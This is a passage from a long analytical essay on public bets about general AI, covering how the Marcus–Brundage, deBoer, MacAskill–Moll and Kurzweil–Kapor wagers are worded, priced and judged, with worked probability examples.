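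One success doesn't show that a system could formalise 20 papers out of 20. A system that formalises 95% of papers would pass the test only 36% of the time, and it would need a rate of almost 97% for an even chance. But unlike in the writing tasks, Lean can check whether a proof is complete, so the system can keep trying as long as its budget allows. The main risks would be that it states a theorem wrongly or that a paper's proof contains a real mistake. The Lean project now runs a public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems that need at most about a page of extra definitions, which is close to the condition in the amendment. To settle task 10, someone has to choose 20 papers and run the test. AI looks most likely to pass this task already, though Marcus and Brundage placed it among those that stretch the very best people.

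### Evidence or wording

On 2 September 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann announcements, Marcus wrote that the number of the ten challenges AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He was counting only tasks that AI had been shown to do. Under the bet, a task also counts if a system could do it at modest cost, even if nobody has tested one on 20 papers or ten new films. His figure can therefore be a fair count of demonstrations and still be too low as a forecast of what the judges will decide.

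For films, novels, games and proofs, the disagreement is mainly about evidence. The wording has gaps, but both sides would recognise a good performance, and they could find out within weeks how systems compare with people. For obituaries, briefs and programs, the result depends on what "bug-free" and "without hallucinating" mean. If they mean no errors at all, good professionals fail too. If they mean no more errors than good professionals make, AI may be close, or may already meet the standard on some of these tasks. More testing will measure the error rate, but the judges have to decide what rate is acceptable.

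The argument over the Riemann hypothesis is almost entirely about wording. Marcus accepts the proof, and Alpöge openly describes his own part in it. Even if they agreed on every fact, the judges would still have to decide how much help counts as "little". Judging the books and screenplays depends on taste, but that would matter only once a machine had produced something that divided the critics.

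Even a generous ruling on task 9 would give Brundage only one of the three prize-level tasks. Unless AI also wrote a great book or screenplay, he would need all seven tasks that aren't prize-level, including bug-free code. A strict reading of "bug-free" could then decide the bet for Marcus, even if AI did the other six well. With about a year to go, this makes Marcus more likely to win. It also means that if he wins by one task, the result will be weak evidence for his view that today's AI is far from general.

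## Predicting economic effects in place of abilities

Marcus and Brundage will need judges to decide what "bug-free" code is and how much human help counts as "little". Some skeptics avoid such arguments by predicting that the economy will stay within normal limits, rather than predicting what AI can do. Government statisticians publish figures for unemployment, output and wages independently of any bet, and the loser can't easily argue that 19% unemployment was really 17%.

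In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026), the writer Freddie deBoer complained that people were treating forecasts about AI as evidence, and said he would take extreme claims seriously only when someone could show him the effects. He offered to bet Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, $5,000 that the US economy would still be basically "normal" three years later. In a passage quoted by the economist Arnold Kling in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose economic terms because they are "more-or-less objective and measurable", whereas terms such as AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly".

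### deBoer's 17 conditions

For deBoer to win, 17 conditions must all be true on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them, and its traders gave him a 61% chance in February 2026. The table shows nine of the conditions and the chance traders gave each one in April on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*. The other eight concern inflation, profits, inequality and similar figures.

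| Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is 18% or lower | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 have a job or are looking for one | 87% |
| No occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Labour productivity has not grown by more than 8% in any year, or 20% in three years | 78% |
| The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
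| Employment in professional and business services has not fallen by more than 35% | 87% |
| The median wage in computer and mathematical occupations has not fallen by more than 60% in real terms | 92% |
| The richest 0.1% own less than 30% of all wealth | 87% |

These limits are very wide. In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer said he had found it hard to set limits that a catastrophe unrelated to AI wouldn't break. Unemployment had reached about 15% in 2020 because of the pandemic, so a limit of 12% would have been risky.

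But wide limits also let a lot of upheaval count as normal. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The bank Goldman Sachs expected a temporary rise of about half a percentage point. If AI replaced enough office workers to push unemployment to 16%, deBoer could still win, even though Amodei would be right and Goldman Sachs badly wrong.

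Some of the limits also make others almost redundant. If GDP rose by 35% while total hours worked stayed the same, productivity would also rise by roughly 35%, well above its 20% limit. GDP could reach its upper limit first only if total hours worked grew by about an eighth, since 1.35 / 1.20 = 1.125. The productivity limit is therefore the main test for an AI boom. It allows growth of 6.3% a year for three years. Productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025 and by an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer.

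### Why the condition on occupations is the weakest

Traders thought the condition deBoer was most likely to lose on was that no occupational category would lose half its jobs. He refers to the categories of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the bureau classifies jobs at several levels and he doesn't say which he means. It lists 23 major groups, such as healthcare support, and more than 800 detailed occupations, some of which employ only a few thousand people. Kling calls the condition rash, because deBoer could lose the whole bet if some small category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. One trader on Manifold suggested interpreters and translators as a likely case.

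The number of categories matters as well as their size. Suppose each category has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs in three years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 23 major groups does so is 1 − 0.999²³, or 2.3%. For 800 detailed occupations, it is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or 55%. DeBoer's wording could refer to either major groups or detailed occupations. If it refers to detailed occupations, he could lose because of a program that only translates, which would have little bearing on general AI.

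The date is also a problem because the latest figures available on 14 February 2029 will probably describe May 2027, only 15 months after the offer. The bureau surveys occupations each May and usually publishes the results the following spring. The conditions don't specify whether the bettors should use those figures or wait for later ones. The bureau also sometimes redraws its categories, so an occupation's count can fall because statisticians have moved some of its workers to another category. DeBoer could fix most of this by naming the 23 major groups and a particular release of the data.

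### Alexander's reply

In his answer, quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), Alexander put his median date for general AI in the early 2030s and thought it might take a few more years to affect the economy this much. He wrote that he would make "the same bet for 2036". By 18 February the two had not agreed on terms. According to TBPN Digest, deBoer saw the reply as a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

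That would be a fair complaint against someone who had predicted mass unemployment by 2029, but Alexander doesn't seem to have done so. DeBoer described him as a signatory of AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. Alexander had already explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 412* that he rewrites some of the AI 2027 team's drafts but doesn't represent the team.

Alexander published his own forecasts in June 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines general AI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and 50% by 2034. He calls the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives a 25% chance that it is shorter than three years and 50% that it is shorter than ten.

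Interpolating between his dates gives a chance of about 30% that general AI arrives by February 2029. Even if it had arrived on the day of deBoer's offer, AI would have had only three years to take over half of knowledge work. The chance that it does so by deBoer's date is at most 0.30 × 0.25, or about 7.5%, if the two estimates are independent. Someone with these views had good reason to ask for more time. If he had accepted the three-year bet, he would have been relying mostly on a recession or a few bad years for translators to win it.

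His counteroffer wouldn't work with the same limits, though. GDP has to grow by 10.5% a year to rise 35% in three years, but by only 3% a year to do so in ten, which is about the US average since the Second World War. DeBoer could therefore lose the longer bet in a good but ordinary decade.

### The growth bet of August 2026

The philosopher William MacAskill, together with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, made a simpler bet with the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, under which MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 against $240,000. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter Q up to the end of 2033,

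Y(Q) ≥ 1.15 × max Y(q), taken over all quarters q up to Q − 4

where Y is US real GDP per person, as published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). In words, output per person has to be at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier.

Comparing output with its earlier peak prevents a recovery from counting as a boom. Suppose output per person stands at a record 100 at the end of 2028, falls to 84 in a deep recession by the end of 2029, and recovers to 98 by the end of 2030. It grows by 16.7% in the last year (98/84 − 1). If the bettors compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, MacAskill's side would win, although people would still be producing less than in 2028. Under the actual terms, output per person has to reach 115. The example is plausible, since US output grew by about 12% in the year after the worst quarter of the pandemic.

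The threshold also makes the bet depend on how fast the economy grows. If output per person grew by 10% a year for seven years, it would almost double, and Moll and Ho would still win. Most economists would consider such growth extraordinary, so a win for the skeptics would not mean that the economy had stayed normal.

Another clause defines the population as human beings only. If official statistics ever included AI systems, output per head could fall sharply while everyone became richer. For example, if output rose by 20% in the year that statisticians first counted as many AI systems as people, the official figure per head would fall by 40%. Under the clause, the bettors would instead record a 20% rise.

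The BEA publishes three estimates for each quarter, about a month apart, and sometimes changes its figures years later, so the bettors had to decide which number counts. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the third estimate. A first estimate of 15.2% followed by a third of 14.9% would not win the bet for MacAskill's side. A first estimate of 15.8% would win it immediately, and a later revision to 14.8% would not reopen it. The bettors accept a small risk of paying the wrong side so that the bet can end.

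MacAskill's side can win early. If the figures for the second quarter of 2030 meet the condition, Moll and Ho pay that year. Moll and Ho can't win until the BEA first publishes its estimate for the last quarter of 2033, in early 2034. The bettors adjust the payments for inflation, so waiting doesn't reduce their value.

Most of the conditions in DeBoer's offer, by contrast, depend on the state of the economy in February 2029. If unemployment reached 25% in 2028 and fell to 17% by that February, he would still meet the unemployment condition. The growth bet's rule is better for finding out whether a disruption happened at all.

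Official figures may not capture what a bet is about. If people replaced paid consultations with free advice from an AI system, measured output could fall even if the advice was just as good. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, describes a bet designed to avoid this problem. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan has promised to count production that official accounts leave out, such as things AI systems build in space for their own purposes. This covers more possibilities, but someone has to estimate output that no agency has measured, so the bettors lose much of the advantage of using statistics.

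### When the economy changes without general AI

Neither deBoer's conditions nor the growth bet requires AI to cause the economic change. US output grew by 18.9% in 1942, when the country was arming for war. A comparable mobilisation before 2034 could win the growth bet for MacAskill's side even if AI had stopped improving in 2026. DeBoer could lose because of bad events as well as good ones, since a depression or a war could break several of his limits at once.

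Lower thresholds make this problem worse. Vasco Grilo's *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (2025) describes his bet that US unemployment would be below 8% in 2027. The loser donates to a cause the winner chooses, $2,000 if Grilo loses and $1,000 if Manheim does. Unemployment reached 10% in 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI. Manheim said he was betting partly on rapid progress in AI and partly on a recession, because he was pessimistic about US economic policy. If he wins, the result alone won't show which of his two reasons was right.

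Bettors could require that AI caused the change, but economists often disagree about causes for years, and a judge would have to choose between them. Or they could pick a figure closer to the work that AI is supposed to take over. A reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed betting on whether employment in knowledge-based fields would fall by 5% by the end of 2027, and thought a fall of 10% by about 2030 would be a more reasonable test. With these thresholds, bettors would detect an effect of AI much sooner than with deBoer's 35% for professional and business services, but an ordinary recession could also cause a fall that size much more easily. No threshold rules out both missing a real effect of AI and mistaking a recession for one, so bettors have to decide which error they would rather risk.

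### When general AI exists and the economy stays normal

A general AI might also exist without changing the economy much by the deadline. Governments could bar it from medicine or law. Running it could cost more than paying the people it would replace, or firms could take years to reorganise their work around it. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He expects AI to spread faster, but thinks regulation could hold it back for a long time.

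DeBoer's own argument from history supports this. In his interview he said that the internet and the smartphone had reshaped society, yet productivity and GDP were growing at nearly the same rate as in the mid-1990s. He meant that people should expect AI to have a mundane effect too. But if the internet's effect barely shows up in growth figures, they are a poor measure of what a technology can do.

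The events of 2026 so far fit this pattern. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he did not see a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Yet the time horizon of the best models roughly tripled between February and September. Smaller effects may already exist. Transformer cites a Stanford study from November 2025 that found a 13% decline in the early-career jobs most exposed to AI. A decline of that size matters a great deal to people leaving university, but it would fall far short of any of deBoer's limits on employment.

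Alexander's forecasts show how little a normal economy in 2029 would reveal about general AI. He gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027. If it does, his figures imply at least a 75% chance that AI will still be doing less than half of knowledge work in February 2029. Suppose that deBoer wins whenever AI is doing less than half of it, and always wins if there is no general AI. After a win for deBoer, the chance that general AI had arrived by 2027 would be

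(0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 1) = 20%

A reader who started with Alexander's views would lower the probability only from 25% to 20%. It would fall further if AI could break deBoer's limits well before doing half of knowledge work, which is plausible. Even so, believers could accept the result without changing their minds much. Kling gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but he isn't persuaded by skepticism about AI and thinks AI will break many or all of the limits within six or eight years.

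### Which claim about general AI such a bet tests

An economic bet comes closest to testing the claim that general AI won't arrive by a stated date, but the test is indirect because the outcome depends on how quickly people adopt AI as well as on what it can do. A skeptic who underestimates AI's abilities can therefore still win if people adopt it slowly.

A normal economy in 2029 or 2033 would be almost no evidence that general AI is impossible, or that present methods can't produce it. It also wouldn't refute people such as Jensen Huang who claim that general AI is already here, unless their definition requires AI to have taken over a large share of paid work. Explosive growth would be more informative. Outside a war, it is hard to see how output per person could rise 15% above its previous peak in a year unless machines had taken over much of what people do. Such growth would be strong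 evidence against skeptics who expected little from AI by 2033, but it would not prove that any single system was general, because many specialised systems might have produced it together.

Economic criteria are a good way to test predictions about the economy, such as Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment and deBoer's belief that the world in five years will look much like today's. Someone choosing a career or planning unemployment insurance may care more about these predictions than about whether a system counts as general AI.

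A skeptic who doubts the technology itself should bet on what AI will be able to do, and could add a separate bet on its economic effects with the same deadline. If a system passed five of the six tasks in the draft clause for 2030 while employment stayed normal, the skeptic would have been wrong about the technology but right about its effects. If no system passed but AI had put a large share of office workers out of work, the task list would have been a poor measure of the abilities employers pay for.

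## Setting the odds and the stakes

Once a skeptic and an opponent have agreed on what would count as general AI, they have to decide how much each of them will pay if wrong. Suppose a bettor stakes s dollars against an opponent's S dollars and has a probability p of winning. The bettor's average gain is

p × S − (1 − p) × s

A bettor breaks even on average when the probability of winning is p = s / (s + S), the bettor's own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. A bettor with a lower probability of winning loses money on average.

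Miles Brundage stakes $20,000 against Gary Marcus's $2,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. Marcus breaks even at about 9%. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, William MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even at 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%. The terms list this as the "implied probability" of explosive growth.

### What the odds reveal about belief

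If the five people in the growth bet care only about their average winnings, the odds imply that MacAskill's side puts the chance above 20% and that Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho put it below. MacAskill could think it is 25% or 70%.

We can infer even less about Marcus's beliefs from the odds in the other bet. The terms are so generous that he would make money on average with only a 10% chance of winning, but someone 99% sure of winning would accept them too. Marcus and Brundage noted in their announcement that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and advised readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. We can infer something about Brundage's beliefs, because he would need a very high chance of winning to break even.

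However, both men will donate their own sums anyway, so the bet decides only who directs the money. Compared with each man choosing for himself, Brundage could gain control of $2,000 or lose control of $20,000, so he still breaks even at 91%. But if he thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as one given to his own, losing costs him the equivalent of only $4,000, and winning gains him $400. For both men, reputation is probably a stronger incentive than the donations.

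### The value of money after general AI

The break-even formula assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the winner in one outcome as in the other. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives an example where this fails. A political expert believes a candidate will win an election, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster for her country that she wouldn't care about any money she won from it. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and anyone who infers her beliefs from her bets will be misled.

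People who expect general AI soon can be in a similar position. If it makes everyone rich, they will have less use for another $1,000, and if it kills everyone, they will have none. Let m be the value of a dollar to the winner in the transformed world, as a fraction of its present value. The optimist then breaks even at

p = s / (s + m × S)

At odds of 4:1, as in the growth bet, this gives:

| Value of a dollar after the change (m) | Optimist's break-even probability |
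|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 71% |

If m is 0.25, an optimist who gives explosive growth a 40% chance should refuse odds of 4:1, while a skeptic who gives it the same chance should accept them, because the skeptic pays only in a world where money matters less. The bet would then separate people who think explosive growth is more likely than not from those who don't, so the 20% chance implied by the odds would be misleading.

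Nobody knows what m will be. In a discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one commenter argues that an extra dollar is worth less to people as they consume more, and that new products have historically weakened this tendency without reversing it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money will buy far more once machines can replace human workers. For someone who lives on a salary and would lose it, m could easily be above 1. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks, so the money's value to him depends on how much such charities can still achieve by then.

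One remedy is to pay the winner in something that should rise in value if the optimist is right. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett on whether world output will exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in any single year before 2043. If it does, Caplan pays whatever $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 in July 2023 has become by then. If it doesn't, Barnett pays whatever $500 invested the same way has become. Caplan chose shares because $2,000 in cash would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett is right. Suppose shares end up worth four times as much after explosive growth as they would without it, adjusted for inflation. This would exactly offset an m of 0.25 and bring Barnett's break-even probability back to 20%. But AI could enrich companies outside the index, or governments could tax the gains away.

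### Waiting, default and hedging

The growth bet may last more than seven years. If Moll and Ho had to keep their $240,000 in an account that only matched inflation, they would give up what it could earn elsewhere. At 5% a year above inflation, the money would grow by about $98,000 in seven years. They can win only $60,000, so they would be worse off even if they won.

The bettors avoid this cost by not setting any money aside, but then the winner has to trust the loser to pay. If MacAskill thought he had only an 80% chance of being paid if he won, his break-even probability would rise from 20% to 24%. The growth bet consists of three bets between pairs of people, which limits the damage from a default. If Ho couldn't pay the $200,000 he might owe, MacAskill could still collect from Moll.

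Long bets also need a rule in case someone dies. Caplan's bet with Barnett is canceled if either man dies. In Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a death cancels the payment, but a substitute judge still names a winner.

Adjusting the stakes for inflation, as the growth bet does, keeps their buying power constant. It does not correct for m, because m also depends on how much the winner needs what the money buys.

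A bettor's other bets and investments matter too. *Betting odds* (2015) gives an example from the economist Noah Smith. One opponent gave Smith 50:1 odds against inflation going over 5%, and Smith gave another opponent 25:1 odds against the same outcome. With $100 bet on high inflation in each case, high inflation would win Smith $5,000 from the first opponent and cost him $2,500 to the second. Low inflation would cost him $100 and win him $100. He could not lose money overall, so his bets did not show what he expected inflation to do.

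Similarly, a programmer who fears losing her job might bet on general AI as insurance, even at odds that lose money on average. Someone with most of his savings in AI companies might bet against it for the same reason. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that most bets are too unusual to offset with another bet or investment. That is true of a bet on ten particular tasks, but a partial hedge is enough to change the odds a person will accept.

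### Paying the optimist in advance

Someone who expects AI to end the world has no use for winnings afterwards, so the other side can pay first. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan (2017) explains that he paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that humans failed to align with their purposes has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if that person inherits more than $200.

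Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain and pays $200 only if the world survives. If he valued a dollar equally in 2017 and 2030, he would gain on average as long as he thought the chance of this kind of doom was above 50%. But the bet is also a loan. Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan describes his side as mainly a bet that interest rates stay below this after inflation. Yudkowsky wouldn't have to repay a bank after the end of the world either, so if he could have borrowed from one at less than 5.5% above inflation, that would have been better for him than the bet, however likely he thought doom was. The bet is therefore weaker evidence of his beliefs than the 50% threshold suggests.

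A larger bet has the same problem. In 2024 Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Greg Colbourn supports. Colbourn agreed to pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs were still alive. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) calculates that he could otherwise have earned 20% on the money by then, so he needs to get back 60% of what Colbourn owes him to break even, and he expected to get back about 90%.

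Colbourn is in effect borrowing at 21% a year above inflation. When a commenter told him an ordinary loan would be cheaper, Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income, though he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%. He said his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger. Colbourn has since taken $250 from Caplan and will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists in January 2030 (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

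Bettors on general AI could use the same method. The skeptic pays the optimist $4 now, and the optimist pays back $5 if general AI hasn't arrived by the deadline. Leaving interest aside, the optimist gains $4 if it arrives in time and loses $1 if it doesn't, so the odds are still 4:1 and the break-even probability is 20%. The value of money after general AI no longer matters, as long as the optimist spends the $4 before it arrives. But then the skeptic has to rely on the optimist's future income for repayment. If the optimist saves the money for repayment instead, they lose most of the benefit of receiving it early.

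### How safe conditions add up to a risky bet

Freddie deBoer wins his proposed bet on a normal economy only if all 17 of his conditions hold in February 2029. If the conditions were independent and each had a 97% chance of holding, the chance of all 17 holding would be 0.97¹⁷, or about 60%.

The chance that all his conditions hold depends heavily on how closely they are linked, as prices on Manifold show. In April 2026, traders gave nine of the conditions chances between 71% and 92%. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all nine holding would be only 22%, and the other eight would lower it further. However closely they are linked, the whole list can't be more likely to hold than its least likely condition, which stood at 71%. In February, Manifold's traders had put the whole list at 61%, much closer to 71% than to 22%. They evidently expected most of the conditions to hold or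 fail together, as they would if either AI transforms the economy or nothing much happens. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prices come from different months and partly different traders.

If Alexander had matched deBoer's $5,000, deBoer would have needed a 50% chance of winning to break even. With a 61% chance, he would have gained $1,100 on average, and with a 22% chance, he would have lost $2,800 on average. One trader thought that each condition, except perhaps the one on occupations, had at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If so, deBoer could remove almost all his risk by dropping the occupations condition.

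### Scoring published probabilities

Instead of betting, people can publish their probabilities and let others score them later. The most common measure is the Brier score,

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives four events chances of 90%, 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first two happen. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so the score is 0.50 / 4, or 0.125. Another forecaster is certain about all four events and wrong only about the fourth. That one mistake adds 1, the largest possible squared error, so the score is 1 / 4, or 0.25, the same as for someone who answers 50% every time.

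It also rewards honesty. If someone believes that an event has probability p but announces f, the score that person should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the announcement, and it is smallest when f equals p. Forecasters who want a good score should therefore announce the probability they believe. A bet shows only whether the bettor's probability is above or below the break-even point. The score also doesn't depend on what money will be worth after general AI.

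But a single score means very little. Shane Legg's 65% for general AI by 2028 would score 0.12 if it arrives and 0.42 if it doesn't, so his score depends on one event. Caplan's *What a Bet Shows* concedes that most individual bets also prove little, but says that a long record, such as his own 14 wins out of 14, is much better evidence. How much better depends on how likely each bet was to succeed. The chance of winning 14 coin tosses in a row is 1 in 16,384, but someone who accepts only bets with a 95% chance of success will win 14 in a row about half the time. Brier scores also look better on easy questions, so the fairest comparison is between people who answered the same ones.

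General AI can only arrive once, so forecasters would need related questions to build up a record. The skeptic and the optimist could each publish a probability for each of the six tasks in the 2030 clause, for the end of every year from 2027 to 2030. If somebody ran the test each year, each of them would have 24 forecasts to compare with the results, though these would not be 24 independent pieces of evidence.

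### Should people have to bet on what they say?

Tabarrok (2012) gave the best-known argument for betting in his title, *A bet is a tax on bullshit*. People who talk carelessly lose money, and he later added that the prospect of losing makes them think more carefully before they speak. A reader on Econlib (2016) applied the argument to politics, saying that people who aren't confident enough to risk a tiny part of their wealth on a claim shouldn't use it to justify a policy that restricts everyone else.

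The growth bet shows that arranging a bet can improve a claim. Moll made his first proposal on 14 August 2026, and MacAskill replied with terms the same day. By the next day they had added rules that a recovery from a recession would not count as a boom and that only humans would count as population. The bet's value seems to come more from these precise terms than from the money. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Tabarrok says he would side with Moll, but that the disagreement is real and neither side is talking nonsense.

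The economist Tyler Cowen objects that a duty to bet would tax ideas. Caplan's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* replies that it would mostly tax people who think aloud and then refuse to back down when listeners criticise them. Such a duty is reasonable for someone who keeps saying that general AI will arrive by 2028, but not for someone still working out what the term means.

A refusal to bet is hard to interpret because it can depend on a person's wealth as well as their beliefs. Suppose each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. Someone with $20,000 would need a 63% chance of winning to bet $10,000 at even odds, while a millionaire would need only slightly more than 50%. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a former machine-learning engineer who had left a well-paid job to work on AI safety offered $1,000 against $100 that general AI would arrive within five years. He said he couldn't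 afford a large bet, so he offered 10:1 odds to make it interesting. His career change probably cost him far more than $1,000, and is better evidence of how seriously he takes AI.

Stakes may also be too small to discipline anyone. Another Econlib reader asked whether all of Caplan's outstanding bets came to even $1,000, and called the sums a pittance compared with his salary. Losing in public could still hurt him, but publicity can tempt people into bets they expect to lose. A commenter on the bet between Grilo and Colbourn thought it slightly harmful when people present such bets as tests of belief but hope attention for their cause will make up for the loss. Well-known people may refuse a bet only because they are tired of being asked. In *Some points on betting*, Eli Dourado describes frequent hostile or odd challenges to his claims, and supposes that Cowen, with over 20 times as many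 followers, finds such challenges exhausting.

It would be fair to expect public forecasters to give a probability and a date, and to leave betting optional. All of them can make such a forecast without risking money, and others can score it.

### Odds and payment terms for the 2030 prediction

Suppose the skeptic gives a 15% chance that a system will pass the test for 2030, and an optimist gives 40%. Any break-even probability between the two lets both expect to gain. At 3:1 it is 25%. The skeptic expects to gain 0.85 × $1,000 − 0.15 × $3,000, or $400, and the optimist expects to gain 0.40 × $3,000 − 0.60 × $1,000, or $600. The third clause could read:

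> On 31 January 2027 each side publishes its probability that a system will pass, and lists any job, investment or other bet that would gain or lose from the result. The skeptic pays the optimist $3,000 that day. If a system passes, the optimist keeps the money. If the test takes place and no system passes, the optimist repays the $3,000 with interest at 2% a year above US consumer price inflation, plus $1,000 adjusted for the same inflation. If nobody wins, the optimist repays only the $3,000 with that interest. Payment is due within 60 days of the result, or by 1 March 2032 if there is none. If the optimist dies, the estate owes the money. Before signing, the two sides agree on a fund to pay for the test, whatever its result.

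The optimist gets the money while it still has its ordinary value, and the interest compensates the skeptic for waiting. The skeptic still has to trust the optimist to repay, so the bet should be between people who know each other, for a sum the optimist could repay in 2032.

The fund is necessary because the test costs far more than the stakes. With the secret task included, it could take 2,800 hours of paid work, or $112,000 at $40 an hour. Neither side would spend that to win $1,000 or $3,000, so without a fund the bet would probably end with no winner. Making the loser pay for the test would distort the odds. A losing skeptic would owe $115,000 and a losing opponent $113,000, which would move the break-even probability from 25% to about 50%. The bettors could look for a sponsor, use fewer cases, or bring in more people on each side, as the growth bet did.

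A skeptic who insists on the stricter terms, with every model in the same simple harness, should offer longer odds. If those terms lowered the optimist's estimate from 40% to 25%, the optimist would expect only to break even at 3:1. Odds of 5:1 would lower the break-even probability to 17%, and the skeptic could still expect to gain if the stricter terms lowered the skeptic's estimate to 8%.

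## Who judges, and how past predictions were settled

The clauses drafted so far for 2030 specify the tasks, the system and the money, but the two sides could still disagree about what happened. They need to agree beforehand on who or what will decide. Bettors have five main choices, all of which can fail.

| Who or what decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| An official figure | The agency changes its definitions or publishes nothing. The US has no official unemployment rate for October 2025, because a government shutdown stopped the survey. |
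| A named test | The organisers close it, as happened to the Loebner Prize, or it contains errors, as SWE-bench Verified did. |
| A panel | The members can't agree, or they lack the records they need. |
| A website's administrators, or whoever wrote the question | They clarify the terms after people have staked money, and their ruling binds only the people who bet on that site. |
| Concession by the loser | The loser refuses to concede, or the other side claims victory too early. |

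Panels suit questions of judgment, but they are limited by the evidence available to them. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* describes a $1,000 bet in which three judges, agreed on in advance, will review the top 20 AI papers published in December 2026. For each paper, they will decide whether an AI agent did the research after a person gave it a single high-level goal. A finished paper doesn't show how often a person intervened, so the judges will depend largely on what the researchers tell them.

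### The rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor wrote much more detailed rules for their bet. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). The Long Now Foundation hosts the bet, and the winner chooses the charity that gets the money. When the foundation's betting site opened, Wired reported that stakes count as donations from the day of the bet, so the loser can't refuse to pay.

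*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) assigns the test to a committee of three. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve or send someone in their place, and these two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses. If either man is unavailable by then, the foundation appoints someone to represent his views, guided by the essay he wrote in 2002 on why he would win.

The committee picks three judges and three human competitors, called foils, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews in one trial. All four candidates try to seem human and may lie about their lives.

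The computer must then convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

It is worth working out how a perfect imitator would do. If the judges can't tell the candidates apart, their rankings are random. Suppose each judge calls the lowest-ranked candidate the machine. A computer that meets the ranking condition then always meets the other one too, because if two judges put it last, its median rank is 1 and every foil's is higher. Counting all the possible rankings gives

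P(pass one trial) = 9/16 ≈ 56%

A machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would fail a single trial almost half the time. Kurzweil's rules call for at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. If one of three is enough, the machine has a 92% chance of passing the session. If it must pass two, the chance is 59%, and if it must pass all three, 18%. The committee, which will include two members representing the bettors, will have to choose how many are required.

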